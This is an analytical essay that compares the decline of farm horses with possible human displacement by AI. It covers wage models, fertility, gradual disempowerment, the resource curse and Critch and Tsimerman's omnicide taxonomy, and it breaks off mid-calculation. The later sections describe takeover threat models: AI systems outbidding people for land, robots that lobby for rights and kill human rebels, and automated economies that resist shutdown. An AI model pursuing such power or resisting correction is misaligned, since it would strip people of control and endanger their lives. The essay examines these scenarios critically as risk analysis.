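American farms had 21.4 million horses at the start of 1915, according to the wartime newspaper item *Less Horses*, and the number of mules peaked at 5.9 million in 1925. The combined number of horses and mules fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to under 3.4 million in 1958, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), written for the Department of Agriculture. The decline sped up as tractors improved, from about 3 per cent a year between 1920 and 1940 to 6 per cent in the 1940s and 10 per cent after 1950.

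Slaughter explains less than half of this decline. By Csorba's figures, the number of horses and mules on American farms fell by 11.4 million between 1940 and 1958, while federally inspected plants killed about 3.4 million, mostly for dog and cat food. Even in 1952, the busiest year, the plants killed only about one in twenty of the remaining animals. The figures leave out exports and uninspected slaughterhouses, but many of the slaughtered animals were probably old and would have died within a few years anyway.

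The herd shrank mainly because owners stopped breeding replacements. *Decline of Horses*, an American newspaper item from the 1920s, reported about half as many foals in 1924 as in 1918. Only 11 per cent of farm horses were under four years old. In a herd of constant size where every horse lived to twenty, the share would have been 20 per cent.

Britain killed a larger share of its horses. It had about 3.25 million working horses in 1901, half of them on farms, according to SPANA, a charity for working animals. By March 1947 only 434,000 farm horses remained in England and Wales. Meat was scarce after the war, and an MP complained in Parliament that a horse was now worth more dead than alive (Hansard, 1954). British slaughterhouses killed 17,000 horses in 1938 and 86,000 in 1948, according to The Spectator (1953). *The Saving of the Railway Horse*, from Jane Badger Books, cites an animal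 charity's estimate that owners sent 719,500 farm horses to slaughter between 1939 and 1952, while the total number of horses fell by about 1.5 million. If those numbers are right, slaughter was equivalent to nearly half the fall.

A few horses survived because people were fond of them. In 1954 the public in Northampton raised £540 to buy nine railway horses that lorries were about to replace. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *An Enduring Bond*, horse numbers in the United States and Canada eventually rose again because people wanted horses for company and recreation.

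### From horses to workers

The Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison between horses and human workers famous. In a passage quoted by Fabius Maximus (2015), he expected humans to lose their central role in production much as horses lost theirs in farming. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, also used horses to show that productivity figures can be misleading. As tractors replaced horses, the harvest per remaining horse rose, so horses seemed to be getting more productive while they were becoming useless. Output per worker could rise in the same way while employers needed fewer workers.

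The economic historian Gregory Clark wrote that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed" (reproduced in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*). Feed was expensive partly because growing it took so much land. Around 1915, horses and mules ate the produce of about a quarter of American cropland.

### How someone could have a job and still starve

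Economists usually answer fears about machines by pointing to comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a job if doing it means giving up less of other kinds of output than it would for anyone else. Even someone who is worse than a machine at everything will almost always have a comparative advantage in something. Suppose that a machine and a person could each do one of these jobs for a year:

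| | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | 1,000 | 1 |
| Medical appointments | 1,000 | 100 |

The machine is better at both jobs. But it gives up one chip design for every appointment, whereas the person gives up only a hundredth of a design, so the person has a comparative advantage in appointments. Suppose there are enough machines to do some of each job, and a chip design sells for $10. An appointment must then sell for $10 too, or the machines would all switch to whichever job paid more. A clinic would pay the person up to $1,000 a year.

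Suppose that a plot of land can either grow one person's food for a year or hold solar panels that power two machines. Each machine earns $10,000 a year and costs $6,000 apart from its power, so an AI company would pay up to $8,000 a year for the plot. A farmer has to match that rent, so a year's food costs at least $8,000. The person has a comparative advantage and a job, but earns only an eighth of the cost of that food.

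The price of food rises this far only if companies can keep adding machines. If they ran out of chips after covering a tenth of the land with panels, they wouldn't bid for the rest, and food would stay cheap.

The economics writer Noah Smith makes an optimistic case that depends on a limit of this kind in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). Computing power is scarce, so it should go where it earns the most, leaving other work to people, who don't need it. In one of his examples, an AI could earn $1,000 from a medical appointment and a human doctor only $200, but the same computing power could earn $2,000 in electrical engineering, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the doctor. Smith thinks people in a very rich society might pay $300 for a haircut, so the jobs left to humans could pay well.

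Smith allows one major exception. If companies can turn more energy into more computing power, they might bid up the price of energy until people can't afford fuel or food. He expects governments to prevent this. When he reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, two years later, he said it could be read as an argument for some limit on data centres. He also doubts that energy will be the main constraint, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. But newer factories make far more powerful chips. The world's computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and another thousandfold by 2025, despite the rising cost of factories.

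### Wages under full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modelled what happens to wages as machines become able to do every task. At first automation raises wages, because machines make the whole economy more productive and people are still scarce in the tasks that only they can do. Labour stops being scarce when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

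K / (K + L),

where K is the amount of capital, including machines, and L is the amount of labour, measured so that one unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. With ten times as much capital as labour, this happens at 91 per cent. In that example wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then drop by about 85 per cent. A worker who had seen pay rise throughout most of the transition would have little warning of the fall.

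In Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the process is complete. Their chosen values imply a final wage of about 36 per cent of the starting wage, while the economy grows by 18 per cent a year. At today's prices, someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $18,000 would struggle but could survive, while someone living on $3 a day would be left with about $1. When Korinek and Suh added a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that received a tenth of all income, wages eventually collapsed even though some tasks were never automated.

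Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reached a more cheerful result about wages. Restrepo assumed that computers will be able to do all valuable work, and that computing power will keep growing. In the long run, a worker whose job computers can also do earns

wage = A × C,

where C is the computing power needed to replace the worker and A is what each unit of computing power adds to output. This wage stays positive but stops rising with the economy, so labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because the machines are numerous enough to do both kinds of work and set the price of each.

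Restrepo nevertheless found that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, some workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This result differs from Korinek and Suh's because the two models have different starting points. In Restrepo's model, workers produced everything with labour alone before AI, so they could do so again. Korinek and Suh's workers began with plenty of capital, which automation then drew into other tasks. In their model, the wage after full automation equals what people would earn with no capital. Their starting point is closer to that of a present-day worker, who would not do well in a zone without machinery.

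Restrepo's argument also has an exception much like Smith's. A zone without AI would have to outbid AI companies for land and energy. Restrepo replies that wages and rents together would still rise, and that society owns the land as well as its labour. But a tenant might lose more in rent than other people gained. Neither model can show whether anyone would starve, because neither includes a minimum that people need to survive, and Korinek and Suh's typical household owns the machines as well as supplying the labour.

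Other economists doubt that people will become so easy to replace. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends the model to include physical tasks that take enormous computing power to automate, and finds that humans could keep those jobs for a long time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still have to check machines' work and take responsibility for it. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, thinks that humans would share the fate of horses only if three things were true at once: AI could work without any human involvement, there was more computing power than useful work for it, and finding new uses for it cost too much.

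These present limits are good reasons to expect delay, but AI companies are trying hard to remove them. Comparing AI computing capacity with human brains gives a rough idea of how long the delay might be. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at 10^22 operations a second. Eight billion human brains, at 10^16 each, would perform about 8,000 times as many. If AI capacity doubled every year, it would match the brains' total in 13 years. With Restrepo's high estimate for the brain, 10^18, it would take about 20. Neither number is a forecast, because a machine may be able to do a job with much less computation than a brain uses.

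### How far machines had replaced workers by December 2026

By December 2026 AI was widely used but had replaced few workers outright. About a quarter of American businesses used it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily.

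Young workers show the clearest signs of displacement. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found from American payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 13 per cent, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, using Danish records up to 2024, found that AI had practically no effect on pay or hours. Confident predictions of displacement can also be wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Garicano reports that demand for them and their wages had reached record highs by 2025.

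Robots were further behind. The International Federation of Robotics counted 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, about one for every 770 employed people worldwide. General-purpose robots were only starting to enter factories. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success, but this was a proof of concept.

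These modest figures are not reassuring in light of the horse comparison, because employment can stay high until machines can do the last few tasks. England had more working horses in 1901 than ever before, about seventy years after the first passenger railways, because trains created work for horses at both ends of the line.

### What people have that horses lacked

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own shares, houses and land, but most own very little. The World Inequality Lab estimates that the poorer half of humanity owns about 2 per cent of the world's wealth, and many of them rent the land or rooms where they live.

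Even large owners need somebody to enforce their rights. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that humans could live on income from their property as long as they and the machines obeyed the same laws. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, doubts that such an arrangement would last once people had no leverage. Suppose that AI makes resources ten times as productive, so people could live as well as before on a tenth of the resources. In Mohseni's model, an AI that did not care about people and could not be harmed by them would gain by leaving them that tenth only if its output would fall by more than a tenth without them. If people contributed less than that, their property would depend on the AI's goodwill.

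Leontief's own answer to the comparison with horses was that people can reason and, in a democracy, vote. But the V-Dem Institute estimated that 72 per cent of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2024, and voters in democracies may also lose influence as governments rely on them less.

Transfers would be affordable. Giving everyone on Earth $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, would take about 5 per cent of present world output, and a much smaller share if AI made the economy grow as Korinek and Suh expect. The amount would have to rise if machines drove up the price of food. A bigger difficulty is that a government can tax only income within its jurisdiction. If most of the income goes to companies in the United States and China, people in Nigeria or Bangladesh will depend on foreign aid, which was only about 0.33 per cent of rich donor countries' national income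 in 2024. In that respect the poorest countries have most to fear from an automated world economy, even if every rich country supports its own citizens.

Unlike horses, people can also organise a revolt. But a revolt is of little use against a data centre on another continent, whereas the Swing rioters could walk to the barns they burned.

### Fewer births

Horse owners decided how many foals to breed, whereas people mostly decide for themselves whether to have children. In more than half of all countries, they already have too few to keep the population stable in the long run, according to the United Nations. It estimated that women worldwide had 2.25 children each on average in 2024, just above the roughly 2.1 needed. The rate was about 1.6 in the United States and 0.75 in South Korea. The UN still expects the world population to grow to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s before it starts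 to fall.

If fertility stays constant, the time in which a population halves is roughly

T = G × ln 2 / ln(2.1 / F),

where F is the number of children per woman and G is the length of a generation. With 30 years to a generation, and no migration, this gives:

| Children per woman | Years to halve |
|---|---|
| 1.8 | 135 |
| 1.6 | 76 |
| 1.4 | 51 |
| 1.0 | 28 |
| 0.75 | 20 |

Even at these rates, a population with many young adults can keep growing for decades before it shrinks. If women worldwide had an average of 1.6 children, the population would take about a thousand years to fall from eight billion to one million. Even at South Korea's rate, it would shrink by only about 3.4 per cent a year, a third as fast as the number of American farm horses fell in the 1950s. People would have a long time to notice and respond, and groups that continued to have large families would make up a growing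 share of the population.

AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, could speed up the decline in fertility if they replaced human relationships. In a 2025 survey by Brian Willoughby and colleagues, about 19 per cent of American adults said they had chatted with an AI system that simulated a romantic partner. But no study has yet shown that companions reduce births, and they can't explain most of the decline so far. South Korea's fertility rate fell below one child per woman in 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out.

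Companions that talk to people every evening might well influence family size, as soap operas appear to have done in Brazil. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea found in 2012 that Brazilian women had fewer children after a television network reached their area with soap operas about small families. But companions could also encourage lonely people to meet others.

Losing work to machines might affect births too. Massimo Anelli, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella (2024) compared American regions and found that those with more industrial robots had fewer new marriages and more divorces. Married couples had fewer children, but births outside marriage rose and the overall birth rate did not change. But those regions still had jobs and welfare payments. If wages fell below the cost of food, many couples would have fewer children because they could not feed more, and the birth rate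 alone would not show whether they had chosen this freely.

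## Gradual disempowerment and the dispute over whether people would resist

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken, all together, the protections that people have and horses lacked. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and attention, so those that treat people too badly tend to fail. They think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because nobody has lived without it.

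The dependence would end if firms and governments replaced people wherever machines do better, even if no AI system sought power. Competition would push them to do this, since any that refused would fall behind.

### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Firms therefore need people as workers and as customers. If machines did the work and no government redistributed the income, people would have less to spend, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. This change could begin before machines can do the work, because students and employers may stop paying for training in skills that AI seems likely to acquire. The resulting shortage of skilled people would make AI more attractive.

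Culture, meaning beliefs, customs and art, has always needed people to pass it on. A belief that ruined its followers usually lost ground when their community failed, which limited the harm it could do. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud gave the extreme example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. The example is weaker than it sounds, because the Cathars expected celibacy mainly of their clergy, and it took a crusade and the Inquisition to destroy them. Still, if AI systems wrote and spread most ideas, an ideology hostile to humans could outlast its human followers.

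Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed rulers towards more responsive government. Kulveit and colleagues expect this need to fade as AI companies supply the taxes and AI systems do the administration. Soldiers may overthrow a government that does too much harm to the people they come from, and they can refuse individual orders. An automated army would weaken both restraints. People might go on voting, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain what the law is.

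### How failure spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of the three systems to correct another would only shift the burden between them. If wages collapsed, for example, the state could tax AI companies and support everyone else, but it would then depend on those companies for revenue, and people would depend on the state for food. The companies could also spend part of their profits on lobbying against the tax and buying media outlets. If the state stepped in to protect people from manipulative AI content, it would gain control over what they hear.

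Their historical example is the tobacco industry, which used its wealth for decades to influence public attitudes and the law. The industry eventually lost much of that fight, though too late for millions of smokers. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 12 per cent in 2022.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how correction could become harder. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement, fewer people keep the expertise and standing to challenge the machines' decisions. Eventually people still have votes and formal authority but no real power. Sienicki and Sienicki set a stricter test for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it, so dependence on machines is not enough. Kulveit and colleagues explain well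 how people could lose influence, but they give less support for their claim that the loss would be permanent, and much of that support relies on automated policing.

### From lost influence to death

Kulveit and colleagues write that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction", because it would be global and permanent and because human flourishing takes a large share of the world's resources. They describe the mechanism only briefly and give no model or estimate. AI systems might outbid people for land and energy, or firms might stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive because people no longer spent enough to make this worthwhile.

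They do quote Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. According to Wilbin, Duvenaud gives a 70 to 80 per cent chance of "doom" by 2100, but by this he means the destruction of much of what humanity values, which some or all people might survive. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers it unlikely that humans would survive disempowerment for long, though this, like the two estimates, is a personal judgement.

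Powerless people would die only if whoever controlled the resources they need wanted those resources for something else, or wanted the people gone, and nobody able to stop it objected. Farms and pasture cover more than a third of the world's land. But Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek estimated in 2018 that if people gave up animal products, the world could feed itself on about a quarter of that farmland, or less than a tenth of all land. Rulers or machines that cared even slightly about people could spare that much, particularly in a much richer economy, while those that did not care at all would have a reason to take it. We can't tell from incentives alone which kind would be in charge.

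*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the same path from lost jobs to unaffordable necessities. Much of its remedy comes late in that process, in ensuring that people's needs are met. People could therefore lose their economic role and still survive, as long as somebody kept paying for their food.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power. If the money came from AI, spending on schools, wages and welfare would no longer earn a return, and the two doubt that anyone would keep paying. The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies.

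Oil states with similar resource incomes can treat their people very differently. The Intelligence Curse cites a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two small states ruled by autocrats who had taken power in the 1970s. Between 1995 and 2014, both received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, it fell only from 263 to 109, although the country could have afforded to save most of the children who were still dying.

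Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of revolt. Oil-rich autocrats normally keep the money for themselves, but some build a welfare state when the threat of revolt is credible. Oman's sultan came to power in the middle of a communist-backed rebellion that lasted until the mid-1970s. This helps explain why the Gulf monarchies supported citizens whose labour they hardly needed, since those citizens had leverage as potential recruits to a revolt.

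Norway is the main exception among democracies. Its oil fund held more than $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Spending 3 per cent of the fund annually would give everyone about $9,000 a year, not enough to live on comfortably in Norway but far above starvation. Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively strong democracies did not.

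Research on repression partly supports the comparison. Michael Ross studied data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exporters were less democratic than otherwise similar countries. Jacqueline DeMeritt and Joseph Young found in 2013 that governments that relied on oil and gas revenue were more likely to imprison, torture or kill their opponents. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no sign that oil had made them more autocratic; some countries may have had bad governments before they had oil.

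The evidence on civil war is just as divided. Fearon and Laitin estimated that relying on oil exports more than doubled a country's odds of civil war. Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui found that the link disappeared when they compared each country with its own past. Matthias Basedau and Jann Lay found that countries with a lot of oil per person were relatively peaceful, apparently because their governments could afford both generous handouts and large security forces. An automated economy might resemble these very rich oil states more than the poor ones, so it could well be peaceful even if its people were not free.

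Drago and Laine suggest tracking where governments get their money. Company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. A rising share from company taxes would indicate that a government needed its people less, but Norway's success shows that it would not indicate how the government would treat them.

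### Jedlička's objection

In August 2026 the philosopher Petr Jedlička objected that gradual-disempowerment scenarios leave out how people would respond. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down, and they treat society as static and passive while machines take over. He thinks a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back.

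Jedlička expects opposition to AI to produce counter-opposition. Workers in AI companies and in firms that depend on them, whom he calls "AI-loyalists", would have good reasons to defend the new order. People who had lost their jobs or their independence might become "anti-AI radicals". *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous machines. Some humans would therefore benefit from AI for quite a while, which makes it easier to imagine them as loyalists.

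Relationships with machines could deepen the split. Jedlička cites experiments in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak. Some people who grow up with AI companions may want to defend them. Psychologists have found that people often rebel when something threatens a freedom they value, so others may rebel if they feel that machines are controlling them. This part of his case is speculative, since nobody has yet grown up with such machines.

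He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers, the Chinese Communist Party controls both the economy and public debate, and the United States regulates AI lightly. This matters more for extinction than for mass death. Suppose that three blocs each had an even chance of failing their people, independently of the others. All three would fail with a probability of

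0.5³ = 12.5 per cent,

but at least one would fail with a probability of 87.5 per cent. The blocs would not really be independent, because one that automated faster might dominate the rest. Even so, variety protects the species much better than it protects the people of any one country.

Jedlička is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and give reasons why laws and redistribution might not last. They say much less about movements, strikes and civil conflict. His objection also doesn't show that the future would be safer overall, because resistance could start a war as well as stop a slide towards starvation. He accepts that a government might crush a revolt and come out stronger, and he doesn't try to estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

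### A rupture before the machines arrive

The most original idea in Jedlička's paper is the "social singularity". A technological singularity is a supposed threshold beyond which AI improves so much that it transforms the world. A social singularity is a rupture that people cause because they expect such a threshold, whether or not it ever comes. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who believe the bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. With AI, people who feared a takeover could instead prevent it by stopping the research.

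A social singularity requires a response strong enough to redirect how companies develop AI or how governments control it. Protest alone is not enough, and the campaigns against American data centres in 2026 did not meet this standard. De Garis's war would be an extremely violent example of a social singularity.

Europe's rejection of genetically modified crops is a milder precedent. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, mainly because people feared harm that had not yet happened, while American farmers went on planting them. But Europe still imports large amounts of modified soya for animal feed. A country that rejected advanced AI might similarly end up buying it from its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competitive pressure to wear down resistance.

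### What happens when soldiers refuse

Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt and suggest that AI could help a government predict unrest and stop it early. Drago and Laine add that cheap autonomous drones might make armed uprisings hopeless. Whether they are right depends on how much past revolts relied on soldiers refusing to fight.

Successful mass protests seem to have owed a lot to defections by the security forces. *Mass Protests and the Military* (2018), a survey of forty confrontations between dictators and mass protests from 1946 to 2014, calls the military the "ultimate arbiter of regime survival". Stephan and Chenoweth found that major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for violent ones. According to *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016), a nonviolent campaign is much more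 likely to succeed if the security forces defect, and they are much more likely to defect when their opponents are peaceful.

Soldiers can have this effect without mutinying, by arriving late, misunderstanding an order or firing over people's heads. Dawson College's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017) quotes the Serbian organiser Ivan Marovic, who likes to say that "insubordination is easy to punish, but incompetence is not". In Tunisia, senior commanders reportedly went further and refused President Ben Ali's orders to attack unarmed protesters.

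These findings may exaggerate what refusal achieves. Nepstad (2013), in *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring*, argues that soldiers are more likely to mutiny if they get little from the regime and the regime already looks fragile. Some desertions may therefore be a result of a government's collapse rather than a cause of it. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026), in *Disaggregating Defection*, call the evidence that nonviolence increases defection "limited and mixed", partly because earlier researchers lumped different kinds of disloyalty together.

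Refusal can also fail or make things worse. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the government sent other units, which killed hundreds of people or more. Starting in 2011, enough Syrian soldiers deserted to form a rebel army but not enough to bring down the government quickly. The war that followed killed several hundred thousand people.

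Automation would reduce the number of people who have a chance to refuse. Suppose that an order to fire has to pass through n people, and that each refuses with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is

(1 − r)^n.

If an order needs ten people to carry it out, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of refusing, the chance that all ten obey is about 35 per cent. If machines that always obey replaced nine of them, it would be 90 per cent. Real soldiers influence each other, and a ruler can dismiss those who refuse, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect. A law could require military AI to refuse an order to fire on unarmed citizens, but the government giving the order would probably control the software too.

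Bahrain gives some idea of what an army without local loyalties can do. Its Sunni monarchy had long recruited Sunni police and soldiers from abroad, who had few ties to the country's Shia majority. When mostly Shia protesters rose up in 2011, these forces stayed loyal, Saudi Arabia sent troops to support them, and the uprising failed. An inquiry commissioned by the king linked 35 deaths to the first two months. Even when a revolt is hopeless, rulers still need a reason to kill the people at their mercy. Bahrain's monarchy had little to fear from its own soldiers, but it did not go on to exterminate or starve the people who had challenged it.

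The prospect of automated armies is therefore a stronger objection to predictions of late resistance than to predictions of early resistance. In 2026 armies still consisted mainly of people who could refuse orders, and a social singularity would by definition come early. But people might have little reason to revolt at that stage. If wages rose during most of the transition and collapsed near the end, as in Korinek and Suh's model, the worst grievances could arise after machines had replaced human soldiers.

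Automation could also endanger rulers, because anyone who gained control of the machines could seize power without persuading an army. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is gradual disempowerment, in which much of the military becomes automated, followed by a coup or some other sudden loss of power.

### Owners, voters and AI advisers

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. He argues that if machines did all the work, the income would go to their human owners, and governments could tax any income AI systems earned for themselves. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and these leaders are few enough to coordinate. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of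 all humans by well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replies in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that giving everyone a personal AI representative would help only at the margin, because states and corporations would have AI systems of their own. Duvenaud adds that good advice doesn't guarantee coordination, since people can see a world war coming and still fail to prevent it. Governments might also refuse to let citizens have AI that would help them organise an effective protest.

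This is a reasonable reply for ordinary citizens, but it works less well for the leaders Davidson has in mind. They would control their own institutions' AI systems, at least at first. They would lose power too only if competition were so fierce that they kept delegating even after their advisers had warned them. Davidson finds this possible but not very plausible, and Kulveit and colleagues don't describe in any detail how it would happen.

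Davidson recognises that ownership would protect fewer people than his argument might suggest, because most people own very little. Even large owners can lose their influence when an economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrialists despite a strong starting position. Most of these families did not go hungry, however, so the example is much better evidence of lost influence than of a threat to life.

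Voters could do more, at least where democracy is already strong, as it was in Norway. Duvenaud is pessimistic even about this. He argues that if people's only income came from the state, they would have to campaign constantly for a larger share, and governments would want to limit their influence to keep politics stable. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different worry, that institutions may already serve people less well than Kulveit and colleagues assume. In that case, societies would start with less ability to correct course than the scenario assumes.

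Davidson also thinks that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that people will understand it better once it begins. In an interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, who studies the concentration of power at the research organisation Forethought, suggested remedies such as ensuring that several branches of government have access to the best AI systems, so that they can check each other.

If Davidson is right, a few people would keep control of the machines while everyone else lost their influence. That makes extinction less likely, since those few people would presumably want to live, but it is much less reassuring about mass death. Valentino found that mass killings usually begin with small groups of powerful leaders, and leaders with automated armies would need far fewer people to carry them out.

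## Critch and Tsimerman's five stories of mass death

Kulveit and colleagues say little about how people who had lost their influence would die, which is mostly what *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* is about. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote it in 2025 because people who hear warnings of extinction often ask how it would happen. It contains five short stories in which all or almost all humans die. Tsimerman has since won a Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, and in September 2026 the two founded an institute for the theory of AI safety, as Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*.

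### How the sorting works

Critch and Tsimerman sort omnicides into five categories. The first is unintended omnicide, in which nobody meant to kill. The other four are omnicides intended by a state, by an institution such as a company, by an individual or small group, and by an AI system. An event that fits several categories goes into the first one that matches in this order, so that no event is counted twice.

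Every case of mass death is either intended or not, so the question about intent covers them all. The list of possible killers is not quite complete, because a mass movement such as de Garis's Terrans is neither a state nor a small group, at least until it seizes a government. Critch and Tsimerman also define intent broadly. They borrow a legal doctrine under which someone who shoots at one person and kills another is still a murderer, so a war that killed everybody would count as intentional even if each side had meant to kill only enemy soldiers.

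A classification can cover every case without being useful. In *TASRA*, an earlier taxonomy of harms from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) point out that one could sort disasters by whether they fall on a prime-numbered day of the month. Sorting by intent is more useful because different causes of death call for different remedies. A treaty might restrain states, for example, but it would do little about unplanned starvation.

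Critch and Tsimerman don't cover remedies or estimate how likely each path is. They also leave out extinction through falling births, because they consider killing more abrupt and so more urgent. Because each event counts under only one path, the total chance of omnicide is the sum of the chances of the five paths. If each were 2 per cent, the total would be 10 per cent, and a perfect remedy for one path would still leave 8 per cent. But nobody has a good way to estimate these numbers, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes experts' overall estimates of doom as gut feeling. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, Tsimerman says that when people ask which dangers matter to him, his main answer is "all of them", though his own priority is the science of superintelligence.

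Each story is only one example from its category, so finding a flaw in the story doesn't show that the category is safe. A flaw can still show which steps the deaths depend on.

### Starvation that nobody planned

In the unintended story, AI systems take over business correspondence in 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. The robots are patient listeners and pleasant to look at, and many people come to treat them as friends. Many robots argue fervently that they are sentient, because people have trained or asked them to. By the end of the decade, some countries give certain robots legal rights like those of humans. Politicians promise to do whatever their AI advisers recommend, and eventually some countries let AI systems run for office.

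In 2030, fleets of unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon do almost all paid work, buy most of what the economy produces and outnumber human voters. Some countries treat owning intelligent robots as slavery and ban it, so few humans have any income from them. In one region after another, it becomes more profitable to cover farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines than to grow food. People protest, but they have too little money and too few votes to matter. When some turn to violence, the machines kill them as pests. Most of the others starve within a few years of the end of farming.

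The dates already look too early, since general-purpose robots were only starting to enter factories in December 2026. A more serious problem is that these robots pledge to give their earnings to charity, and feeding starving humans would be an obvious cause and a cheap one in such a rich economy. The story is plausible only if the robots' friendliness and generosity are shallow, or if they care much more about each other than about humans.

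It is also generous to call these deaths "unintended". The machines kill the rebels deliberately, and everyone can see the others starving, though no one wants any of them to die.

People could starve even if robots couldn't vote. Critch and Russell tell a similar story in which robots have no legal rights. Companies adopt software that gives managers better advice, then let it do the managers' jobs. Firms that keep human staff can't match their competitors' prices and close. Automated companies in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from people. For a long time it supplies people with cheap goods. By the time people are certain that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, farmland and drinking water are running out, and people depend on the companies for their basic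 needs, so even a successful shutdown might cause a famine.

Both stories can happen only if nobody with enough power keeps land and water for growing food. Robot votes could lead to this, and so could dependence on companies that nobody can stop.

### How much land the machines would need

Solar developers can already outbid farmers for a field. American cropland rented for an average of about $160 an acre in 2024, and developers often pay several times as much. They still take very little land, because they can sell only a limited amount of electricity. For everyone to starve, demand for electricity would have to grow until solar panels covered nearly all cropland.

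The energy think tank Ember put world electricity generation in 2024 at about 30,900 terawatt-hours, an average of 3.5 terawatts. A large solar farm yields roughly 10 watts per square metre, counting nights, clouds and the gaps between panels. Supplying all the world's electricity this way would therefore take

3.5 × 10^12 W / 10 W per m² = 3.5 × 10^11 m²,

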